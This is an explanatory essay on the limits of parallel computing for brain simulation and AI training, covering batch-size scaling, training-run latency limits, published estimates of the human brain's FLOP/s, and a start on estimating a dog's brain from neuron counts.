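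Végh gives more weight in practice to context switching, in which a processor saves its place in one task and loads another. He says each switch takes about 20,000 clock steps. SpiNNaker, a machine built for brain simulation, was meant to handle around 1,000 neurons on each core, and he calculates that switching between them would take ten times as many clock steps as a 3 GHz processor has in a millisecond. But a program can update a thousand neurons in a simple loop without treating each as a separate task. In a simulation he cites on an ordinary supercomputer, updating neurons took a tenth of the time, and he counts that tenth as switching overhead. But updating neurons is useful work that the processors do in parallel.

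The communication problem is more serious. A neuron may send its spikes to between 1,000 and 10,000 others, and processors that finish a time step together tend to send their messages together, which clogs the network. In *How Deep the Machine Learning Can Be* (2020), Végh attributes the cap of 10,000 to the time step combined with these bursts. He adds that a hierarchy of connections, which keeps much of the traffic local, might cut communication about a hundredfold and raise the cap by the same factor. In another paper, *Which scaling rule applies to Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), he guesses a gain of only about 1,000. His estimates range from a thousand to 10 million, depending on the assumptions.

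One of Végh's broader predictions now looks wrong. In 2020 he guessed that a supercomputer would start to slow down once it had a little under 10 million cores, unless its designers changed how the cores communicate. LineShine, the fastest machine in the June 2026 ranking, has 13.8 million. But the ranking's test needs little communication between cores, so this is weaker evidence about simulating brains. Later measurements of actual brain simulators are more direct evidence about his claim than any derivation.

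### Splitting up the training of an AI system

AI developers face the same problem, but they can redesign their software to suit the chips. A language model is a neural network with many layers, each of which multiplies its input by large grids of numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the network, calculate how each parameter should change to improve the predictions, and average these changes over the batch to get the gradient, which they use to update the parameters. Each step needs the parameters from the previous one, so the steps must run one after another, as must the layers within each step.

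*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes how developers divide this work. The simplest way is to split the data among several groups of chips. Each group holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch, and the groups then combine their gradients. To do this, each group must receive about two numbers per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, that is 400 gigabytes per step for each group, or 400 megabytes per chip if a group has 1,000 chips.

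Developers can also split the model by layer, so that one group of chips holds the early layers and passes its results to the group with the next ones. This needs little communication but leaves chips idle. If a batch moves through in one piece, only one group works at a time. Cutting the batch into m smaller pieces lets the groups work simultaneously, like an assembly line. With P groups, the share of time each group sits idle is then (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m), or 11 percent for eight groups and 56 pieces. Newer schedules fill the gaps with calculations that can wait, and can remove the idle time entirely.

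Splitting within a layer means cutting its grid of parameters into blocks and giving each chip one block. The chips must then add up their partial results at nearly every layer, so developers usually split layers this way only among chips with very fast links. If the blocks are square, using four times as many chips cuts each chip's arithmetic to a quarter but its communication only to half, so communication takes up a growing share of the time.

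(Some models also consist of separate "experts", and each token visits only some of them, so developers can place different experts on different chips.)

Large training runs combine these methods. In a simplified case where only network traffic matters, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the best way to use 16 times as many chips is to split each layer into four times as many pieces and to double both the number of model copies and the number of layer groups.

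These schemes show a weakness in Végh's extension of his argument to AI. He counts one message for every connection between two layers, so doubling the width of the layers quadruples the messages, while he assumes the computation only doubles. But each connection also needs a multiplication, so the computation quadruples too. A chip that holds a whole block of a layer can also use each number it receives in thousands of multiplications.

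### How large a batch can usefully be

Splitting the data works only while larger batches reduce the number of steps. Each step estimates the gradient from a sample of text, much as a poll estimates public opinion from a sample of voters. When the sample is small, adding text makes the estimate much better, so the model can improve more with each step. Once the estimate is accurate, more text adds little, and the extra chips do redundant work. The batch size where this starts is called the critical batch size.

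Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula for the trade-off that fits their training runs well, except at very small batches. If B is the batch size and B<sub>crit</sub> the critical one, reaching a given quality takes

data = minimum data × (1 + B/B<sub>crit</sub>)

steps = minimum steps × (1 + B<sub>crit</sub>/B)

| Batch size | Data, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
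|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 11 | 1.1 |

If developers add chips in proportion to the batch size, each step takes the same time. Raising the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size then requires ten times the chips and makes training 5.5 times faster. Another tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times faster and wastes most of the computing.

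Bergsma and colleagues report that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and hardly depends on the size of the model. They quote an earlier fit by other researchers, 22.91 × D<sup>0.47</sup> tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. That fit uses a stricter definition, allowing only 20 percent more data than the minimum. It gives about 1.1 million tokens for a run on 10 billion tokens and 30 million for a run on 10 trillion. With a thousand times as much data, the batch can be only 26 times as large, so training takes 39 times as many serial steps.

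*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly, using copies of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at various stages of training. The researchers trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes, then looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens in both models. An older method, which estimates the critical size from the noise in the gradient, gave answers several orders of magnitude too low.

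This suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, it reached a slightly better result in 43 percent fewer steps. Meta had already used growing batches to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, as *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models (2024)* notes.

Better training methods may raise the limit further. *Muon (2025)* reports that Muon, a newer rule for turning gradients into parameter updates, needs 10 to 15 percent less data than the standard rule, and that this advantage holds or grows as batches get larger. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization (2026)*, a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, so even the largest was below the critical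 size.

### Where training runs into latency

A minimum time per step limits how much training fits into a few months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that one grid multiplication, with the communication it requires, takes at least 9 microseconds. A model with 100 blocks of layers has at least 400 such delays per step, which add up to 3.6 milliseconds. At most about 2.2 billion steps then fit into three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can train on about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. By a common rule of thumb, the best model size is one parameter for every 20 tokens, and training takes six operations per parameter per token. The largest possible training run in three months is therefore about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, however many chips are used.

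Efficiency falls long before that, because each chip gets a smaller piece of the work as the machine grows. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. To avoid idle time when using 8-bit numbers, it needs to multiply grids around 900 numbers wide. With smaller grids, the chip sits idle while data arrives from memory or over the slower links between chips. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, three-month runs on H100s start to lose substantial efficiency at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

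The largest sites are approaching that scale. Colossus 2, with nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in three months, a quarter of the threshold, if it ran as a single machine at 40 percent of its peak. But the threshold estimate assumes H100s in groups of eight with fast links inside each group. With fast links between all the chips and a tenth of the latency, the threshold rises to 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

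Batch size matters even more, because the largest possible run grows with the square of it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly, as total computing to the power of 1/6. If the power is instead about 1/3, as the AI company DeepSeek had reported, the efficiency threshold jumps to 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. The 2025 results point to a power between the two, about 1/4, if the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the data and the data grows with the square root of total computing.

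Nobody knows whether that growth continues at the scale of the largest runs, and the levelling-off that Merrill and colleagues found is a reason for caution. Even a constant 17 million tokens, though, is four times the 4 million in the simple calculation and would raise the limits about 18-fold. The threshold of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP is therefore probably too low, and developers may run out of money before they reach the real one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

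Their model also leaves out chip failures, which would make very large runs harder. Allowing more time would make them easier, since doubling the available time quadruples the largest possible run. Developers could also use wider models with fewer layers, but there was little research on how much this would reduce quality.

### One answer or many

A trained language model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 passes through the whole network, one after another. Reading a question is much more parallel, since all its tokens are available from the start.

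To produce a token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory and send the results through every layer. The table assumes a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters and 100 blocks of layers. It uses the H100's memory bandwidth and the 9-microsecond delay from the training calculation, and leaves out everything else.

| Chips working on one answer | Reading parameters, per token | Latency, per token | Time for 1,000 tokens |
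|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.7 ms | 1.8 ms | 5.5 s |
| 80 | 0.37 ms | 1.8 ms | 2.2 s |
| 800 | 0.04 ms | 1.8 ms | 1.8 s |

Using a hundred times as many chips produces the answer only three times faster. Developers can shorten the chain of sequential steps somewhat by having a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead and having the large model check them in a single pass. This helps most when the text is easy to predict.

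The number of answers has no such limit. With 800 chips, one can run 100 copies of the model on eight chips each and serve 100 times as many people. Each copy can also work on many answers at once, because after the chips read a parameter from memory, they can use it for all of them. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one byte, so it could in principle advance around 300 answers in nearly the same time as one, if it had enough memory to keep track of them all.

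Simulating an animal is like computing a single answer, because running more copies doesn't make any of them faster. Ten simulated dogs that each run at a tenth of normal speed perform as many operations per second as one that runs at normal speed, but none of them could react fast enough to catch a ball.

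## How much computation does a mammal's brain perform?

Published estimates for the human brain range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. They differ mostly because researchers want the computer to do different things. Doing the brain's tasks by any means probably takes between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Copying its biology takes about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s or far more, depending on how much of it one copies.

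Researchers can't directly measure a brain's computation in floating-point operations, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. They estimate it from quantities they can measure, such as the number of synapses, the brain's energy use, or the computation an AI program needs to do a similar task. Almost all of this work is on humans, but most of the steps also apply to any mammal whose neurons researchers have counted.

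### Scaling up from the eye

The retina, a thin sheet of neurons in the eye, begins processing an image and sends its output along the optic nerve, which contains about a million axons. Moravec assumed that the retina's function is to detect edges and motion, which computer programs can also do, and estimated that this takes 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second.

The whole brain's computation can be estimated by multiplying the retina's by how much bigger the brain is, a factor that depends on the measure used. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and gets factors from 1,000 to a million. Multiplying Moravec's estimate for the retina by 10,000 gives 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second for the brain, and the full range of factors gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>.

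But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate a moving object's path, signal when something expected doesn't appear, and adapt to different lighting. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict when the cells that feed the optic nerve will fire. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. He is very unsure of these figures, partly because they depend on how the networks would scale to a million cells.

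The two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000, before any scaling. Moravec's figure is probably too low, since it leaves out some of what the retina does. The estimate from neural networks may be too high, because their designers were trying to predict the cells' behaviour accurately and had no need to minimise computation. The retina is also not typical of the brain, since it is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

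### Counting spikes and synapses

The method to which Carlsmith gives most weight starts from the cells. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out much of what happens inside the cell. The cost of such a model is roughly

total FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike + neurons × FLOP/s per neuron + learning

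A human brain has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes arriving at synapses each second.

In the simplest models, each of these events takes about one operation, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case real synapses do something more complicated. That makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the synapses.

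Carlsmith also allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires. With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, the total is again 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The top of the range covers a level of detail that he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

The estimate depends heavily on the firing rate, and older estimates often assumed a much higher rate. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, notes in *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (2015) that Kurzweil used about 200 spikes per second. With that rate and Carlsmith's other numbers, the synapses alone would need between 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

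The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly how the brain learns. One well-studied rule strengthens a synapse when the incoming spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it when the order is reversed. A program can apply that rule by comparing two times whenever a spike occurs, which takes only a handful of operations, well within the budget of 100. Many other changes at synapses take minutes or hours, so a program could update them rarely. But Carlsmith considers learning a significant source of uncertainty, and some of the experts he consulted doubted that his range covers it.

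Brains also signal through hormones, through cells other than neurons and through local electric fields. Carlsmith doesn't dispute that these matter, but he claims they add little to the computation required, since they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted or less common than spikes.

This approach could also give too high an estimate. Counting how often a graphics chip's transistors switch would greatly overstate its FLOP/s, because a single multiplication takes many switches. If the brain likewise uses many spikes to do one useful piece of work, counting spikes will overstate the computation a well-written program needs. This is fairly likely, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's signals.

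Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks with the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is necessary at under 10 percent. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He is a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that they were probably more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole.

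### Comparing brain regions with AI programs

If an AI program does the same job as a known part of the brain, the computation it uses is a guide to how much that part needs. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, made several comparisons of this kind. AI Impacts reports that he concluded the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's worked example uses vision. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, needs about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching that rate takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

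Turning this into an estimate for the brain requires two more numbers. The first is the share of the brain that does the equivalent work. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, but it also helps to guide movement, predict what comes next and learn, so only part of it can be sorting pictures at any moment. The second is how much more computing the program would need to sort pictures as well as a person. Programs like this one make mistakes when pictures are changed in small ways that no human would notice, and they recognize far fewer categories than people do.

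| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the brain doing the task | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.003–0.03% |
| Extra computing to match people | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup>–10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>–3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up his values for both, but the exercise is still a useful check on the spike count. The brain's total would be well above 10<sup>17</sup> only if recognising ten pictures a second uses a tiny fraction of the visual cortex, or if today's programs are thousands of times too small for the job. Either could be true. Drexler's lower figure requires that the programs already do most of what the corresponding tissue does.

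### What energy use can rule out

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much any ordinary computer could compute with that power. Landauer's principle sets the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second.

An ordinary FLOP erases information because it turns two numbers into one, and many different pairs give the same result. If each FLOP erased only one bit, a perfect computer with the brain's energy supply could perform at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's figures, the limit falls to about 10<sup>21</sup> for 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 10<sup>19</sup> for circuits that multiply the way today's chips do.

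This limit applies to a computer that does FLOPs, and the brain may do something else, so the limit isn't quite a ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. In theory, a physical system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits, and a conventional computer might need an enormous number of FLOPs to imitate it.

The brain doesn't look like such a system. If all 20 watts went to 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic events per second, each event would use 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, enough to erase about seven million bits. The brain's tasks would need more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s only if a computer had to perform over seven million operations to imitate one spike arriving at one synapse. Carlsmith allowed at most 100. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the energy limit, though he bases this more on general arguments that biological hardware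 is wasteful than on Landauer's principle.

Existing chips are much further from the limit than brains need to be. The first Colossus drew 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support roughly 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and a machine performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would need about 1,500 watts.

### Measuring messages instead of arithmetic

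AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, prefers to compare brains and computers by how fast they move information, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). A computer's score is the number of links it follows each second while running a test program that searches a huge random network of linked points. In a brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link.

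By this count, the human brain scores between 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. AI Impacts then found that eight supercomputers perform between 500 and 600 FLOP for every link they follow. If brains have the same ratio, the human brain's score corresponds to 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that brains and supercomputers have similar ratios of FLOP/s to TEPS (traversed edges per second), which AI Impacts says it has not investigated. Engineers build supercomputers for heavy arithmetic, and long-distance communication in these machines takes a lot of time and energy. A brain, by contrast, has a physical fibre for every connection. If it does only one FLOP's worth of work for each spike that crosses a synapse, its FLOP/s equals its TEPS, and the estimate drops more than 500-fold.

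Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's internal communication with that of a single V100 graphics chip and got a much lower estimate. According to Carlsmith, Christiano found the two comparable, with the brain if anything slightly behind, which suggests 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less. The choice of machine probably explains part of the disagreement. Data moves far more easily within one chip than between a supercomputer's thousands of processors, so a single chip needs fewer FLOP/s to reach a given level of communication. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

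### What copying the biology costs

The estimates so far leave the programmer free to use any method that gets the job done. Emulation removes most of that freedom, because the model also has to copy the brain's inner workings. In their 2008 study, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the cost at different levels of detail. AI Impacts lists the three that participants in their workshop found most plausible:

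| What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes passing between whole neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrical activity throughout each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Chemical concentrations inside the cells as well | 10<sup>25</sup> |

Colossus 2 has a peak of about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so in theory it could run more than a thousand copies of the spike-level model at once. The electrical model would need about seven such sites, and the chemical model nearly 7,000. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for all the levels they considered ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s.

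Much of the difference between the levels comes from the equations used for each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues list how much computation the common ones require. The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds up the charge from incoming spikes while some of it leaks away. When the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the charge resets. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for how the neuron recovers, which lets it fire in bursts and other realistic patterns. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which came from experiments on the squid's giant axon, reproduces the shape of each spike by calculating how channels in the membrane open and close to let charged particles through.

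The last column of the next table multiplies the cost by 86 billion neurons and 1,000 milliseconds. It leaves out the synapses.

| Neuron model | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for all human neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>–3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Izhikevich, coarse time steps | 10–40 | 9 × 10<sup>14</sup>–3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | a few hundred to over 1,000 | about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> |
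| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | five times as many | about 10<sup>17</sup>–5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the accuracy the modeller wants as well as on the equations. With small time steps, the Izhikevich model can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond, at least as many as the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

Detailed models divide a neuron into short segments, called compartments, because its voltage varies from place to place. Each compartment has its own voltage and channels, and the model calculates how current flows between neighbours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron may be enough for many purposes, though some models use thousands. A brain model with one compartment for every synapse would have up to 10<sup>15</sup> compartments. At 1,000 operations per millisecond for each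 compartment, it would need up to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, which is within a factor of ten of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for the electrical model.

Researchers also simulate an even finer scale, the individual atoms of a single ion channel. These simulations usually cover nanoseconds, and at most a few microseconds, but a channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atomic simulations to supply numbers for simpler models rather than to simulate a brain, or even one neuron.

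### How often to update a synapse

Even the simplest of Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels requires ten times as much computation as the top of Carlsmith's range. Simulating 86 billion neurons with the least demanding neuron model takes only about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which is too little to explain the difference. Synapses can explain it because there are thousands of times as many of them as neurons.

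Many simulators update every synapse at every time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. That makes 10,000 updates per second for each of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, or 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second even if each update takes only one operation. Carlsmith counts operations only when a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second at an average synapse, so the two methods give totals for the same brain that differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

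Programmers can get some of this saving in practice. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last spike. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that this cuts the computing for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks when neurons fire often, because tracking so many events also takes computing. The method is also poorly suited to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously, so in their more detailed model Zanichelli and colleagues apply it only to the synapses.

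The right count depends on what happens at a synapse between spikes. If its state doesn't change, or changes in a way that a short formula can predict, updating it between spikes is unnecessary and the lower count is right. If its state depends from moment to moment on the voltage around it, skipping those updates will produce errors, and avoiding those errors could take a lot of computation.

### From a worm to a human

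Zanichelli and colleagues used two models to estimate hardware needs for several animals. The model that needs less computation combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose effect rises and then fades after each spike. The more detailed model uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken temporarily when they run short of the chemicals they release.

| Animal | Neurons | Hardware needed |
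|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | one modern graphics chip |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | one modern graphics chip |
| Mouse | 70 million | a fairly small cluster of chips |
| Human | 86 billion | a cluster on the scale of the first Colossus |

The assessment covers arithmetic and the memory that holds the changing state of each neuron and synapse. The memory requirements for the mouse and the human are for the richer model. A dog's brain falls somewhere in the wide gap between a mouse's and a human's.

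In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20 graphics chips, and a human brain about 20,000. He estimates that an uncomplicated model neuron, including its synapses, needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and one to ten million operations per second. For the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, that is 86 terabytes to 8.6 petabytes of memory and 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

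If the 20,000 chips were H100s, they could perform 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, more than 20 times what the neurons require. The surplus doesn't help much, since Schons expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data.

Supercomputers' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, with El Capitan, an American machine of the 2020s. El Capitan can do about 42,000 times as much arithmetic per second but has only 540 times as much memory.

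Storage requirements depend just as strongly on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures range from 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 600 terabytes, to 10<sup>28</sup> bits, tens of thousands of times the world's digital storage capacity in 2025.

Both of Zanichelli and colleagues' models also omit the slow chemical signals that change how whole regions behave and the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons. Neither model has lasting changes in its synapses, so an animal emulated this way could not form new memories. The estimates cover only the running of a finished model. Fitting its parameters to measurements from a real brain could take far more computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to say how much.

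### How much can a model leave out?

Dettmers thinks most estimates leave out far too much. He estimates the human brain's computation at 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and regards even that as a lower bound.

Dettmers starts his argument from the dendrites, the branches that carry signals to a neuron's cell body. A strongly stimulated branch can fire a small spike of its own, which boosts the signals in neighbouring branches and may push the whole neuron into firing. Older models left this out and treated dendrites as passive cables. Dettmers compares the process with a convolutional network, a kind of AI program that slides small filters over a picture to find features and keeps the strongest responses. He reasons that if a single neuron does something similar, an estimate should count its computation as that of a whole network.

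The calculation multiplies 86 billion neurons by 200 steps per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and 250 dendrite branches per neuron. It then multiplies the result by five twice to account for signals that remain in the cell from earlier moments.

The total is so large because it multiplies the number of synapses by the number of branches, which is hard to justify. This assumes a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A synapse can affect a distant branch, but only through the voltages in between, so a program can first add up the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches. That takes 10,000 plus 250 calculations rather than 10,000 times 250, or about 240 times fewer.

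The factors for lingering signals have a similar problem. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron's present voltage already reflects its recent input, so there is no need to store any history. Updating the voltage once per step replaces both factors and reduces the computation another 25-fold. These two corrections bring the total down to about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Most synapses are also idle at any given step, and skipping them would reduce the total by perhaps another factor of ten, which puts it inside Carlsmith's range. These reductions remove the reason for believing the higher figure, though they don't show that the lower one is right.

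Dettmers also lists omissions that the arithmetic doesn't address, including the proteins inside neurons, the switching of genes on and off, and the processing of signals in the tiny spines on which many synapses sit. Any of these might be important without requiring much computation. Dettmers himself says the biological machinery mostly serves demands that change over minutes to hours. If each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons had 10,000 genetic variables, and a program updated each variable once a minute with a single operation, the updates would take less than 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. Fast chemistry at each of 10<sup>15</sup> synapses could require far more. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a model that tracks chemical concentrations is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s.

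Dettmers also argues that no program could do the brain's job with much less computation, because evolution has tuned the brain so thoroughly to save calories. But the pressure to save energy acted on slow, wet cells that have to grow from an embryo, fit inside a skull and repair themselves, and evolution could not start again from scratch. Engineers don't face those limits, so a design that is close to the best for neurons may be a poor guide to the best for chips.

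The strongest evidence that single neurons are complicated comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained a deep (multi-layer) neural network to predict when a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron would fire. Carlsmith calculates that running such a network for every neuron in a human brain would take about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, or 10<sup>10</sup> per neuron, which is 10,000 times the most he allowed for.

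The result is evidence against equating a neuron with one unit in an AI program, since a unit does little more than add up its inputs. It is weaker evidence about how much computing a brain requires. A large network that imitates a neuron shows that its number of operations is enough, but a more efficient program might need only a thousandth as many. The network also reproduces the neuron's firing in fine detail, and nobody knows how much of that detail the rest of the brain uses. Because its cells are noisy, the brain may well ignore most of it.

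Experiments could narrow the dispute. Neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving, and a model has to get this right. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can hope to record most of the brain and map its wiring in the same individual. Researchers could then remove details from a model one at a time and see when it stops behaving like the animal.

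### Which assumption drives each estimate

Until then, the choice of assumption matters more than the care taken with the arithmetic:

| Estimate for a human brain | FLOP/s | What the result depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> | The retina only detects edges and motion |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>20</sup> | The networks are not much more costly than the task requires |
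| Carlsmith's spike count | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | Neurons fire at most once a second on average, and each spike costs at most 100 FLOP per synapse |
| Drexler's comparison with AI programs | under 10<sup>15</sup> | The programs do most of what the matching brain tissue does |
| Carlsmith's comparison with image recognition | 10<sup>13</sup>–3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | The share of the brain that recognises pictures |
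| Energy limit | at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Imitating the brain takes no more FLOPs than the bits it could erase |
| AI Impacts' links per second | 9 × 10<sup>15</sup>–3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Brains do as much arithmetic per message as supercomputers |
| Christiano's comparison with one chip | 10<sup>14</sup> or less | Similar communication implies similar computing |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes only | 10<sup>18</sup> | Details inside the neuron don't matter |
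| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10<sup>22</sup> | Voltages throughout each neuron matter |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10<sup>25</sup> | Concentrations inside the cells matter too |
| Dettmers | at least 10<sup>21</sup> | Every synapse interacts separately with every branch |
| A deep network for each neuron | about 10<sup>21</sup> | No cheaper model would do |

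## How much computing would a dog's brain take?

A dog's brain has about 2.2 billion neurons, roughly 3 percent as many as a human's. If computing scales with the number of neurons, matching what a dog's brain does would take between 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and a single AI chip can reach most of that range. Simulating the brain's wiring is harder because the computer also has to store it. A dog probably has around five trillion synapses, and storing them would fill the memory of about 250 H100 chips.

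There seems to be no published estimate of a dog's brain in FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues cover the mouse and the human but no animal in between, and the closest published figures are for cats. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said a house cat has 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each. That makes 1.6 trillion synapses, which he compared with the number of parameters in the largest language models. Converting a synapse count to operations per second also requires knowing how often the synapses are active. A figure for the dog therefore has to come from its neuron count and the human estimates, and the arithmetic is so rough that a factor of two hardly matters.

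### Counting a dog's neurons

Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, counted the neurons in the brains of eight carnivore species. They took half of each brain, separated its main parts and dissolved each part in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, stained the DNA, counted the nuclei in a few tiny drops under a microscope and scaled up to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gave the number of cells. They then used an antibody that binds to the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells were neurons, and doubled the result to get a figure for the whole brain.

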